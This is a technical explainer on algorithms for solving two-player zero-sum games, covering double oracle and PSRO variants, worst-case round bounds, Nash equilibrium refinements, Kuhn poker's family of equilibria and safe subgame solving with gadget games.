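Basic counterfactual regret minimisation stores totals for every information set, so it cannot handle games with too many information sets to fit in memory. The double oracle algorithm needs only a way to find best responses. It keeps a short list of strategies for each player, solves the game restricted to those strategies, and adds each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy until no strategy outside the lists would help either player. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a version that uses neural networks to learn the best responses. Fictitious play also relies on best responses, but to the opponent's average past play rather than to an equilibrium of the strategies found so far.

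### Rock-paper-scissors from one starting strategy

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the algorithm to plan routes for a robot crossing a building in which an opponent has hidden sensors. An oracle is any procedure that takes a mixed strategy and returns a best response to it, and the algorithm uses one for each player. It starts with one arbitrary pure strategy per player and then repeats three steps:

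1. Find an equilibrium of the game restricted to the listed strategies. This small game is the meta-game.
2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's half of that equilibrium, searching all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add the two best responses to the lists, or stop if both were already there.

If both players start with rock, the algorithm solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds.

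| Round | Each player's list | Meta-game equilibrium | Best response in the full game | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 2 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 2 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | a third each | nothing gains | 0 |

Double oracle keeps rock and paper on its lists when it adds scissors, so in round 3 it solves the whole game. A learner that trains only against its opponent's latest version would return to rock instead. Double oracle had to add every action because the only equilibrium uses all three.

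### Why exact best responses lead to an equilibrium

Let $(p,q)$ be the meta-game equilibrium in some round, and let $u$ be player 1's expected payoff from it. No strategy on player 1's list earns more than $u$ against $q$, and no strategy on player 2's list holds $p$ below $u$. Suppose the oracles return strategies that are already on the lists. Player 1's best response to $q$ then earns at most $u$, and because it is the best of all strategies in the full game, nothing else earns more. The same argument applies to player 2, so

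$$\max_x x^{\top}Aq\;\le\;u\;\le\;\min_y p^{\top}Ay.$$

The duality gap, the left side minus the right, can't be negative, so it must be zero, and $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium of the full game.

The algorithm must stop because every round except the last adds at least one new pure strategy. With $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it takes at most $m+n-1$ rounds. Each round solves a linear program, though, and a single linear program is enough to solve a small game. The method is useful when the full matrix is too big to write down and the lists stay short.

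McMahan and colleagues found that they often do. On one map with 328 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while a linear program covering the whole problem took 104 seconds. Double oracle adds at most one placement per round, so it considered no more than 48 of the 328. In every round, the best responses also bound the value of the game, $v$, between $\min_y p^{\top}Ay$ and $\max_x x^{\top}Aq$. A user can stop as soon as the two bounds are close enough.

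### An exploitable equilibrium halfway through

The proof says nothing about the meta-game equilibrium before the last round. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a small game in which it gets worse:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

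If both players start with A, each could gain 1 by switching to B, so the gap is 2. Once B is on both lists, it is the only equilibrium strategy in the meta-game, because it beats A. But C beats B by 2, so the gap rises to 4. In the next round the players add C and the gap falls to zero. McAleer and colleagues extend the example to nine actions, where the gap rises in every round except the last.

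The meta-game equilibrium protects a player only against strategies on the opponent's list. When a game is too large for the algorithm to finish, training stops at an intermediate round, and the resulting strategy may be more exploitable than the initial one.

Their remedy, anytime double oracle, still has each player mix only listed strategies, but picks the mixture with the best worst case against every strategy in the full game. With A and B on the list, each player plays A with probability 2/3. Each player's worst case is then a loss of 2/3, so the gap is 4/3. The gap never rises between rounds, because adding a strategy to the list leaves all the old mixtures available.

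### The bigger-number game

In the worst case, double oracle adds every pure strategy, and a game with turns can have exponentially many. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that this can happen even when the equilibrium uses a single pure strategy.

In their game, two players each name a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. Equal numbers score 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to name $n-1$, which beats every other number.

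Suppose both players start with 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. In the next meta-game 1 beats 0, so both players choose 1, and the best response is 2. The lists grow by one number at a time until they reach $n-1$. Until then the gap stays at 4, the largest value the game allows, so stopping early does not reduce it.

Other starting points don't help much. Let $m$ be the largest number in the opponent's current mixture. Naming $m+1$ wins 2 points against $m$ and 1 point against anything smaller. Naming a number above $m+1$ wins only 1 point against everything in the mixture, so it can't be a best response. The largest number on either list therefore rises by at most one per round. If the starting numbers are random, both fall in the lower half about a quarter of the time, and the algorithm then needs at least about $n/2$ rounds, so the expected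 number of rounds is proportional to $n$.

With $n=2^k$, the players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game's state only has to record the difference between the two numbers so far. Each new pair of digits doubles this difference and then adds −1, 0 or 1. If player 1 is ahead by 1, the lead stays at 1 only if player 1 writes 0 and player 2 writes 1, as in 1000 against 0111. A lead of 2 or more can never shrink below 2. So after each digit the game has at most five states: the players are level, player 1 is ahead by 1, player 1 is ahead by 2 or more, player 2 is ahead by 1, or player 2 is ahead by 2 or more. A game with 20 digits has about 100 states but over a million pure strategies, and double oracle needs on the order of a million rounds.

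The result depends on counting states in this compact way. A game tree would be exponentially large because it separates the many sequences of digits that lead to the same state. Zhang and Sandholm therefore prove several results, with different assumptions about the game, the starting strategies and the choice between equally good options. The table lists the results for zero-sum games.

| Game | Form of the game | Starting strategies | How the algorithm breaks ties | Accuracy that takes exponentially many rounds |
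|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of $k$ digits | Compact, with the state visible | Any | Any way | Exponentially fine in $k$ |
| Bigger number | Compact, with the state hidden | Random | No ties arise | A constant |
| Bigger number, with every win worth 1 | Compact, with the state visible | Random | Worst-case best responses | A constant |
| One of $k$ one-move games, drawn at random | Small game tree, with the state visible | Worst case | Worst-case equilibria and best responses | About $1/k$ |

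Double oracle is slow to find the exact equilibrium of the string-guessing game because player 2 wins only by guessing player 1's string exactly, so the equilibrium mixes all $2^k$ strings. But the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium reasonably fast, in about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. In the bigger-number game, it cannot reach even a rough approximation.

In the version where every win is worth 1, any number above $m$ is a best response, so tie-breaking greatly affects how quickly the algorithm finds the equilibrium. An oracle that always returned the largest number would find it almost at once. Zhang and Sandholm assume that the oracle always returns $m+1$.

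Zhang and Sandholm's exponential bound for ordinary game trees depends on every choice being unlucky. In their example, player 2 keeps adding best responses that are no better than those already on the list. The example would fail if the algorithm added a response only when that response gained at least some fixed amount. They leave open whether this change would guarantee a polynomial number of rounds on game trees, and whether double oracle can be exponentially slow there without unlucky choices. They report that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate.

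### Best responses learned by reinforcement learning

In a large video game, nobody can compute an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced PSRO in 2017, approximates one by training a neural network with reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. Before each practice game, the program draws one of the opponent's policies (the field's term for strategies) from the opponent's mixture. While the mixture stays fixed, the opponent's moves can be treated as chance events, so any reinforcement-learning method for a single learner works.

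When training ends, the new network joins the list and plays many games against every policy on the opponent's list. The average scores are estimates, and they fill in a new row or column of the meta-game. In the Anytime PSRO experiments on Leduc poker, for example, each pair of networks played 3,000 games. The oracle can also produce other kinds of policy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to write each new policy as a computer program that people can read.

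The proof breaks down because an oracle may find no better strategy even when one exists. Suppose that in round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, both oracles miss scissors and return paper again. Paper is already on both lists, so the algorithm stops and reports a gap of zero, although the true gap is 2.

A bound on the oracle's error would repair this step. If a learned response always earns within $\varepsilon_1$ of the best possible, and the algorithm stops because that response earns no more than $u$, then no strategy earns more than $u+\varepsilon_1$. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for its version of double oracle. If the solution of the restricted game is only an $\varepsilon_2$-equilibrium, the output is an $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$-equilibrium of the full game. But the paper notes that current deep reinforcement learning provides no bound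 on the oracle's error.

The argument that the algorithm must stop also fails, because it relied on a finite supply of pure strategies, and two training runs almost never produce exactly the same network. Developers usually stop when they run out of time or money. Measuring the gap at that point doesn't restore the guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that in large games the measurement also relies on a learned best response, which could miss the same improvement.

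### Variants that need fewer rounds

Several variants try to get more out of each round. None removes the dependence on good best responses.

PSRO mixes complete policies, which is wasteful in games with turns. In an example from the XDO paper, player 1 chooses one of two tables, and both players then play rock-paper-scissors there, knowing which table it is. A pure strategy for player 2 specifies a move at each table, so player 2 has nine. In 122 of 150 runs with exact best responses, PSRO added all nine. Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) instead mixes at each information set, where a player can use any action that some listed policy uses there. A player can therefore combine one policy's rock at the first table with another policy's paper at the second.

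XDO solves this restricted game with a method such as counterfactual regret minimisation. A best response that uses only allowed actions can't improve on the restricted equilibrium, so every round except the last adds at least one action to the restricted game. The number of rounds therefore grows at most linearly with the number of information sets. In Leduc poker, XDO reached a gap of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds PSRO needed.

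However, the number of rounds does not show how much computation they require. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, point out that XDO halves the gap it allows in the restricted game after each expansion. Under the general bound for counterfactual regret minimisation, halving the gap takes four times as many iterations, so 20 expansions multiply the number of iterations by about a trillion. In the worst case, the total work is exponential in the number of information sets. Their version, periodic double oracle, looks for new actions at fixed intervals instead, which makes the bound polynomial.

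**Mixtures chosen against the full game.** Anytime PSRO is the learned version of anytime double oracle. It adjusts a player's mixture while a single opposing network trains to beat it. This takes little enough computation for large games, but unlike anytime double oracle, it does not guarantee that the gap never rises. In experiments, the gap tended not to rise.

**Adding policies that already mix.** Double oracle has to add rock, paper and scissors separately, but adding one policy that plays each a third of the time would reach equilibrium in a single round. Finding such a policy is as hard as solving the game, so *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a rough approximation. In each round, it trains an extra policy against the opponent's current best response and adds that policy's average over the course of training. This came close to equilibrium within a few rounds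 in many of the paper's test games, though the reason for adding the average is heuristic.

**Choosing additions by their effect on the whole list.** Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) begin *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, published in May, with a negative theorem about rules that choose the mixture using only the payoffs between listed policies, as PSRO does when it solves the meta-game. For any such rule and every $N$, there is a symmetric game with $N$ pure strategies in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. They build the game one strategy at a time. Each new strategy beats all the earlier ones and is a best response to the current mixture but not to any previous mixture. The game resembles the bigger-number game, but they can tailor it to any such rule. A better rule of this kind therefore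 cannot avoid the worst case.

Their method, Global PSRO, trains responses to $K$ different mixtures, most of them random. It then estimates how exploitable the best mixture from the list would be after adding each response, and keeps the response that gives the lowest figure. It also adds the opposing policy trained to make that estimate. On a family of games built to defeat a given rule, with exact best responses, the expected number of additions is at most

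$$\min\left\{2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},\;N-1\right\},$$

where $S$ is the number of pure strategies in the equilibrium and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the game. With $S=1$ and ten mixtures, the first term is about 4 if $c$ is 0.5 and about 25 if $c$ is 0.01. This is a large improvement when $N$ is in the thousands, but the theorem covers only these constructed games. For two-player zero-sum games in general, they prove that the method finishes after finitely many additions if the mixtures always include the meta-game equilibrium, ties go to the response to it, and the best responses are exact. In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, its estimated exploitability was about a quarter of standard PSRO's after the same amount of training.

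### A mixture drawn once per game

PSRO outputs a list of networks and a probability for each. The program draws one network according to these probabilities before the game and uses it until the end. If the mixture is an equilibrium strategy of the full game, the player's expected payoff, averaged over that draw, is at least the value of the game. This holds even if the opponent works out during the game which network is playing, because the guarantee covers every opponent strategy in the full game, including those that do this.

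The mixture's guarantee does not apply to any single network on the list. In rock-paper-scissors, each policy in the final mixture always plays one fixed action. A developer who ships only the newest network, or draws one network and uses it for every game, may be shipping the equivalent of "always rock". An opponent who has played against it before can exploit that from the first move.

The 2017 paper used a parallel version of PSRO on a laser tag game to compare a full mixture with its most advanced policy alone. It measured how much reward players lost when they met opponents from a separate training run instead of those they had trained with. On two of the three maps, the full mixtures lost 5.5% and 8.2%, while the top policies alone lost 14.7% and 27%. On the third map, the top policy lost slightly less than the mixture, 11.8% against 15%. These figures don't measure exploitability,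 because laser tag is not zero-sum: a tag earns a point without taking one from the other player.

A developer who wants a single policy can convert the mixture into the equivalent behavioural strategy, but throughout the game the program must then run every network that has positive probability in the mixture, so that it can weight their choices correctly. A single network trained to imitate the mixture would take less compute to run, but errors in the imitation could make it exploitable, as with Deep CFR's average strategy.

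## Behaviour the equilibrium condition leaves free

Every method described so far aims for a strategy that secures the value of the game. Many games have more than one such strategy, and these can behave very differently in the same position. They all do equally well against a perfect opponent, but their differences matter when an opponent makes mistakes, or when a program solves part of a game separately and puts the solution back into the whole.

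### Positions on and off the path

A position is on the path if two players who follow the equilibrium reach it with positive probability. All other positions are off-path. At on-path positions, a player can use only actions that are best responses to the other player's strategy, since anything worse would lower the player's expected payoff. At an off-path position, a player's freedom depends on which player's choices keep the game from reaching it.

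Suppose player 2 can either end a game immediately with a payoff of 0 or let player 1 choose between winning 1 and winning 5. The value of the game is 0 because player 2 can end it. Choosing 5 is better for player 1, but choosing 1 is also an equilibrium strategy. With it, player 1 gets 0 if player 2 ends the game and 1 if player 2 continues, so player 1 never gets less than the value.

The equilibrium condition requires only that player 2 not profit from continuing. If player 1 could also choose to lose 3, player 1 could do so five times in eight, winning 5 the rest of the time, and still be playing an equilibrium strategy. Player 1 would then average 0, and player 2 would lose nothing by mistakenly continuing.

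Koller and Pfeffer noticed in 1997, while using their own game-solving software, that the equilibrium strategies it computed could fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) recall their example in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*. A player is sure of winning \$1, and then the opponent makes a mistake that would let the player win \$10,000 at once. An equilibrium strategy may carry on playing for the \$1.

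A player has even more freedom at positions that their own strategy avoids. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which only player 1 makes decisions. Player 1 can go out, which wins 1, or go in and then choose between a good action that wins 1 and a bad action that wins 0. A strategy that always goes out can specify the bad action for the second decision, because no opponent can force player 1 to face it. The strategy's exploitability is 0 either way, so measuring exploitability can't detect the bad choice. That choice would matter if someone used the strategy to take over a game in which player 1 had already gone in.

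Solvers do not necessarily play well at off-path positions. In counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), once the training opponent stops making a particular mistake, the positions that follow it have zero weight. The player's regrets at those positions then stop changing, and its behaviour there stays as it was.

Linear programming has a different gap, in that it does not define a player's strategy at positions the player avoids. Miltersen and Sørensen explain that the standard program for game trees computes the probability that a player's own choices produce each sequence of actions. The probability of a single action is then the probability of the sequence ending in that action divided by the probability of the sequence leading up to it. At a position the player avoids, both probabilities are zero, so the division is undefined.

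### Refinements of Nash equilibrium

Game theorists have proposed many stricter concepts, called refinements, that keep only some of a game's equilibria.

The simplest refinement is to require an undominated strategy. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent strategy and better against at least one. In the first example, choosing 5 dominates choosing 1. The requirement also excludes a less obvious error described in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007). Player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 0, or let player 2 choose between paying 0 and paying 1. Both options secure the game's value, but ending the game gives up the chance that player 2 will mistakenly pay 1. However, an undominated strategy can still include the bad action in Ganzfried's example, since a player who always goes out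 already wins as much as possible.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the part of the tree that follows a single position, provided that no information set lies partly inside it and partly outside. Subgame perfection rules out winning 1 instead of 5 and the bad action in Ganzfried's example. It still permits player 1 to end the game at 0, because in equilibrium player 2 would have chosen a payoff of 0 anyway. In a drawn chess position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good by this standard, whether it forces an immediate draw or leaves the opponent with only one saving reply. Subgame perfection also adds little in games with hidden information. In Kuhn poker, the small three-card game used earlier to illustrate CFR, the only subgame is the whole game, because every information set covers more than one deal.

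Kreps and Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982 to deal with hidden information. At each information set, the player has a belief about how likely each position in it is, and must play optimally from there on given that belief. The beliefs must be the limit of those Bayes' rule would give if everyone made occasional mistakes, as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. Like subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium still lets player 1 settle for 0.

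In 1975, Selten introduced trembling-hand perfection, which includes mistakes in the definition of equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the version for game trees, extensive-form perfect equilibrium, using restricted games in which every player must choose every action with probability at least $\varepsilon$. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

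In the first example, player 2 now continues by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Choosing 5 instead of 1 then raises player 1's expected payoff by $4\varepsilon$, so player 1 chooses 5 as often as the rules allow. For the same reason, player 1 no longer accepts a payoff of 0 when a mistake by player 2 could give player 1 a payoff of 1.

The drawback of extensive-form perfect equilibrium is that players also guard against their own future mistakes. In Ganzfried's example, a player who goes in will take the bad action with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the only extensive-form perfect equilibrium is to go out, even though going in and then choosing the good action wins just as much as going out. Miltersen and Sørensen cite Mertens's voting game, in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses a dominated strategy.

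In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984, players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own. Miltersen and Sørensen find one by requiring probability at least $\varepsilon^k$ for each sequence of $k$ actions by the same player, instead of at least $\varepsilon$ for each action. In Ganzfried's example, either rule makes player 1 go in and take the bad action with probability at least $\varepsilon^2$. Under the rule for single actions, player 1 can reach this minimum only by going in as rarely as possible. Under the rule for sequences, player 1 can go in most of the time and still go in and take the bad action with probability only $\varepsilon^2$. Both going in and going out are therefore quasi-perfect.

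Extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are both sequential, and therefore subgame-perfect, but neither implies the other (Etessami, 2014, *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*). A quasi-perfect equilibrium in a two-player game also never uses a dominated strategy.

Miltersen and Sørensen show that quasi-perfection still permits strange behaviour, using a game they call Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Bob hides a penny, and Alice wins it if she guesses which side is up. Before she guesses, Bob can openly give her another penny. Giving it is always a mistake. The value of the game to Alice is half a penny.

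The game-theory program Gambit found an equilibrium in which Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift but always guesses heads if she gets one. If Bob gives her the gift after hiding the coin tails up, she guesses wrong and ends up with one penny. Guessing at random would have given her one and a half pennies on average, however Bob had hidden the coin. Her strategy is still quasi-perfect because, under the definition, she may believe that Bob gives gifts by mistake mainly when the coin is heads up.

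Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) rules this out by requiring mistakes that lose more to be much rarer than mistakes that lose less. If one plan earns less than another, the player must use it at most $\varepsilon$ times as often. Suppose Alice favoured heads after a gift. Bob would lose less by giving the gift with the coin tails up than with it heads up, so tails would be by far the likelier mistake, and Alice should guess tails. Favouring tails leads to the same contradiction, so she has to guess at random. The concept's full name is normal-form proper equilibrium because it compares complete plans for the whole game.

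The table shows which concepts permit each of the four errors.

| Concept | Winning 1 instead of 5 | Settling for 0 when player 2 might pay 1 | Planning the bad action after always going out | Always guessing heads after a gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Undominated | excluded | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Subgame-perfect | excluded | allowed | excluded | allowed |
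| Sequential | excluded | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| Extensive-form perfect | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Quasi-perfect | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| Normal-form proper | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |

Normal-form proper equilibrium even constrains the choice between drawing moves. In another of Miltersen and Sørensen's examples, player 1 moves up or down, and player 2 can hold the payoff to 0 after either move. If player 2 makes a mistake, they lose 1 after up and 2 after down. Quasi-perfection allows player 1 to choose any mixture of the two moves, because it doesn't restrict which of player 2's mistakes is more likely. The only normal-form proper equilibrium moves up two times in three, so that player 2 loses the same amount on average from either mistake. An opponent with time to practise for only one of the two positions would then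 benefit equally from practising either. In tic-tac-toe, where every opening move draws against good play, a normal-form proper equilibrium opens in the centre one time in 13.

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, recommend always aiming for a normal-form proper equilibrium, since it is never much harder to compute than a quasi-perfect one. That seems reasonable if nothing is known about the opponent, but the concept assumes an opponent who tries hardest to avoid the mistakes that lose the most, and a beginner's mistakes may not follow that pattern. A chess player who knew which positions beginners usually get wrong would choose differently among moves that preserve a draw.

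Ganzfried lists polynomial-time algorithms for eight refinements in two-player zero-sum games and adds one for a ninth, a version of proper equilibrium that compares single actions instead of complete plans. The running time of these algorithms depends on the size of the game tree, so they don't help when the tree is too big to write down. Ren and colleagues instead adapt regret minimisation, giving every action a minimum probability during training. With a fixed minimum, the developer has to trade accuracy against how quickly off-path behaviour improves, so their method adjusts the minimum during training.

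### Kuhn poker's family of equilibria

Equilibria can also differ on the equilibrium path. Kuhn poker, where each player antes one chip and a bet adds one more, has a family of equilibria that differ in this way.

Player 1 can bluff by betting with the jack, and the probability of doing so, $\alpha$, can be anything from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium. The rest of the strategy then follows from it:

- With the king, player 1 bets with probability $3\alpha$, and calls if player 2 bets after a check.
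- With the queen, player 1 always checks, and calls a bet with probability $\alpha+1/3$.
- With the jack, player 1 folds to a bet after checking.

The factor of three comes from player 2's decision when holding the queen and facing a bet. Calling instead of folding gains 3 chips if player 1 has the jack and loses 1 if player 1 has the king. If player 1 bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, calling and folding are equally good, and player 2 can't take advantage of player 1's betting. The probability of betting with the king, $3\alpha$, can't exceed 1, so $\alpha$ can't exceed 1/3. Player 1's formula for calling with the queen similarly makes player 2 indifferent about bluffing with the jack.

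At $\alpha=0$, player 1 never bets first. At $\alpha=1/3$, player 1 always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. These would look like quite different players, but both lose 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against a perfect opponent, because the value of the game is −1/18.

### Which equilibrium a solver finds

Convergence proofs for self-play don't usually specify which of these equilibria a method will reach. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) compared several solvers on six small games whose equilibria are all known, including Kuhn poker. The solvers stored every probability in a table and calculated payoffs exactly, so random sampling didn't affect the results.

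Of the solvers, CFR+ and regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) differed most consistently. R-NaD pulls each player towards a reference strategy that it updates in stages. In Kuhn poker, it ended close to the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads its probabilities most evenly, while CFR+ reached a much more passive equilibrium. Leal reports the bluffing rates, and the other columns are calculated from the formulas above.

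| | Bets with jack | Bets with king | Calls with queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| R-NaD | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maximum-entropy equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The other five games are payoff matrices. One is matching pennies with an extra safe action that always pays 0. In equilibrium, player 1 can use the safe action as often as they like, as long as heads and tails remain equally likely. CFR+ and R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which plays each action a third of the time, while fictitious play stopped using the safe action. The algorithms differed in the same way in the other two symmetric games.

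CFR+ and R-NaD reached different strategies when the games were lopsided. In one of these games, player 1 has to use the second action twice as often as the first and can put the remaining probability on a safe action. R-NaD played the safe action about 35% of the time, which is the maximum-entropy choice, and CFR+ played it about 18% of the time. Running CFR+ for 200,000 rounds instead of 2,000 moved it slightly further from maximum entropy, so the difference doesn't come from stopping too early.

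Leal then generated 180 random lopsided games by adding one to three safe actions to a random two-by-two game. Both solvers converged on 162 of them. R-NaD found the maximum-entropy equilibrium in every one, while CFR+ found a less random equilibrium in 94%. R-NaD needed its learning rate adjusted to each game's payoffs, and without this it failed to converge on about half of the games.

Any tendency R-NaD has towards random play comes from its first reference strategy, which is normally uniform. When Leal started it from references biased towards or against betting in Kuhn poker, the final bluffing rate varied from 0.08 to 0.18, and each result was an exact equilibrium. Starting R-NaD from a network trained to imitate human games should therefore lead to a different equilibrium than starting from scratch.

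Leal conjectures that R-NaD ends at the equilibrium closest to its initial reference, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For matrix games, this fits known results on linear programs with an entropy penalty. Nobody has proved it for games with turns, and the evidence there is thin. Kuhn poker is the only such game in the study, and the only game of any kind there in which R-NaD clearly missed the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Leal notes that entropy hardly changes between bluffing rates of 0.18 and 0.20, which shows that the miss is small but doesn't really explain it. The effects of neural networks and sampled games on which equilibrium R-NaD reaches are also untested.

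The behaviour of CFR+ has no good explanation yet. Leal replaced regret matching in ordinary CFR with a smooth rule that gives every action some probability, and the results moved even further from maximum entropy. This counts against a commonly suggested explanation, that regret matching drops actions because it ignores negative regret totals.

Leal also tested the chosen strategies against opponents who fold or call too often. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's strategy did at least as well as CFR+'s against all 25 opponents, but the difference was always less than 0.02 chips per hand. That limit is only 2% of each player's one-chip ante, though it is about a third of the size of the game's value. On two of the lopsided matrix games, CFR+'s strategy did better against 17 of the 25 opponents, and the differences were even smaller.

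R-NaD's advantage in Kuhn poker probably comes from betting more often rather than from being more random. Calling a bet with the jack and folding the king to a bet are both clear mistakes, but player 2 can make them only when player 1 bets. If player 2 always made one of these mistakes, player 1 would gain $\alpha/2$ chips per hand, so the best bluffing rate would be 1/3, well above the maximum-entropy rate. If player 2 instead made the mistake of always betting with the queen after a check, player 1 would gain $(1-3\alpha)/6$ chips per hand and would do best never to bluff, so no equilibrium in the family is best against every kind of weak opponent.

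### Solving part of a game during play

All the equilibria of a game have zero exploitability, so a player who only cares about the worst case can ignore these differences if they use the whole strategy in the game it was computed for. Many of the strongest programs for games with hidden information instead compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called the blueprint, and then work out the current part of the game in more detail during play. Researchers call this subgame solving, using "subgame" more loosely than usual to mean all the positions consistent with what both players have seen.

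The right strategy in a subgame depends on how the opponent played before reaching it. Suppose player 2 lays down a coin first in matching pennies, and player 1 then chooses without seeing it. If player 2 has followed an equilibrium blueprint, the hidden coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. A program that solves player 1's subgame on that assumption finds that every reply has the same expected payoff, so always showing heads is a correct solution to the subgame. In the full game, however, that strategy has an exploitability of 1. Solving a subgame on the assumption that the opponent has followed the blueprint is called unsafe solving, because the result can be more exploitable than the blueprint it replaces.

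In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) introduced the first method with a guarantee for the full game. They used it in CFR-D, an algorithm that can solve games too big to store. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains, CFR-D keeps a strategy only for the early part of the game and recomputes the later parts when play reaches them.

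The method adds a decision for the opponent at the start of the subgame. At each of the opponent's information sets there, the opponent can either enter the subgame or stop and take a fixed payoff, equal to what the opponent's best response to the blueprint would earn from that point. Researchers call the result a gadget game, and this version the resolving gadget. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) states that every equilibrium of this gadget game is no more exploitable in the full game than the blueprint.

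The guarantee holds because the blueprint already limits the opponent to at most the fixed payoff at each of these information sets. An equilibrium strategy of the gadget game must do at least as well, so it enforces the same limit at every one of them. The opponent therefore can't gain from the change of strategy, whatever they did earlier.

But the new strategy may be no better than the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with another version of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then either shows heads or tails, winning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or forfeits and loses 1, which is always worse. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the value is 0.5.

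Suppose player 1's blueprint is poor, forfeiting half the time and showing heads the other half. Player 1 then averages 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails, and these become the fixed payoffs in the gadget game. Any strategy that gets player 1 at least these payoffs against heads and tails respectively makes player 2 willing to stop in both cases. All such strategies, including the four in this table, are equilibrium strategies of the gadget game.

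| Forfeit | Heads | Tails | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row is the blueprint. A solver could return it unchanged, including its forfeits, and would have solved the gadget game correctly. Since player 2 always stops in the gadget game, player 1's decision there is off-path, and the equilibrium condition barely restricts it. In the real game player 2 has no option to stop, and player 1 faces that decision every time.

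Another gadget, max-margin, selects the strategy that makes the smallest improvement over the fixed payoffs as large as possible. Its only solution in this example is the third row, which improves on the blueprint by 0.75 against both heads and tails. Max-margin therefore excludes the fair coin, which the resolving gadget allows. The example disproves researchers' widely held belief that max-margin is strictly better than the resolving gadget.

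Kubíček and colleagues propose a refinement for gadget games called the gadget game sequential equilibrium. They require the opponent to enter the subgame with a small probability, or tremble, at each information set, and let these probabilities shrink to zero. The programmer chooses their proportions in advance, and Kubíček and colleagues recommend taking them from the opponent's blueprint strategy. This equilibrium is easier to compute than most refinements because only the decisions added by the gadget need trembles. They modify both linear programming and CFR to find it.

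In the example, player 1 must now plan for player 2 actually entering, so the refinement rules out clear mistakes such as forfeiting. It doesn't necessarily lead to the fair coin, however. If player 2 enters equally often with heads and tails, always showing heads is as good a reply as any other, but it leaves an exploitability of 0.5.

The safety requirement can also rule out a less exploitable strategy. Kubíček and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always plays rock. This blueprint wins 1 against scissors, so a safe replacement must do the same, and only rock does. Both gadgets therefore return the blueprint, which has the worst possible exploitability. Playing each move with equal probability would reduce the player's worst loss from 1 to 0, but the gadgets don't allow any payoff to fall, even one far better than the player needs.

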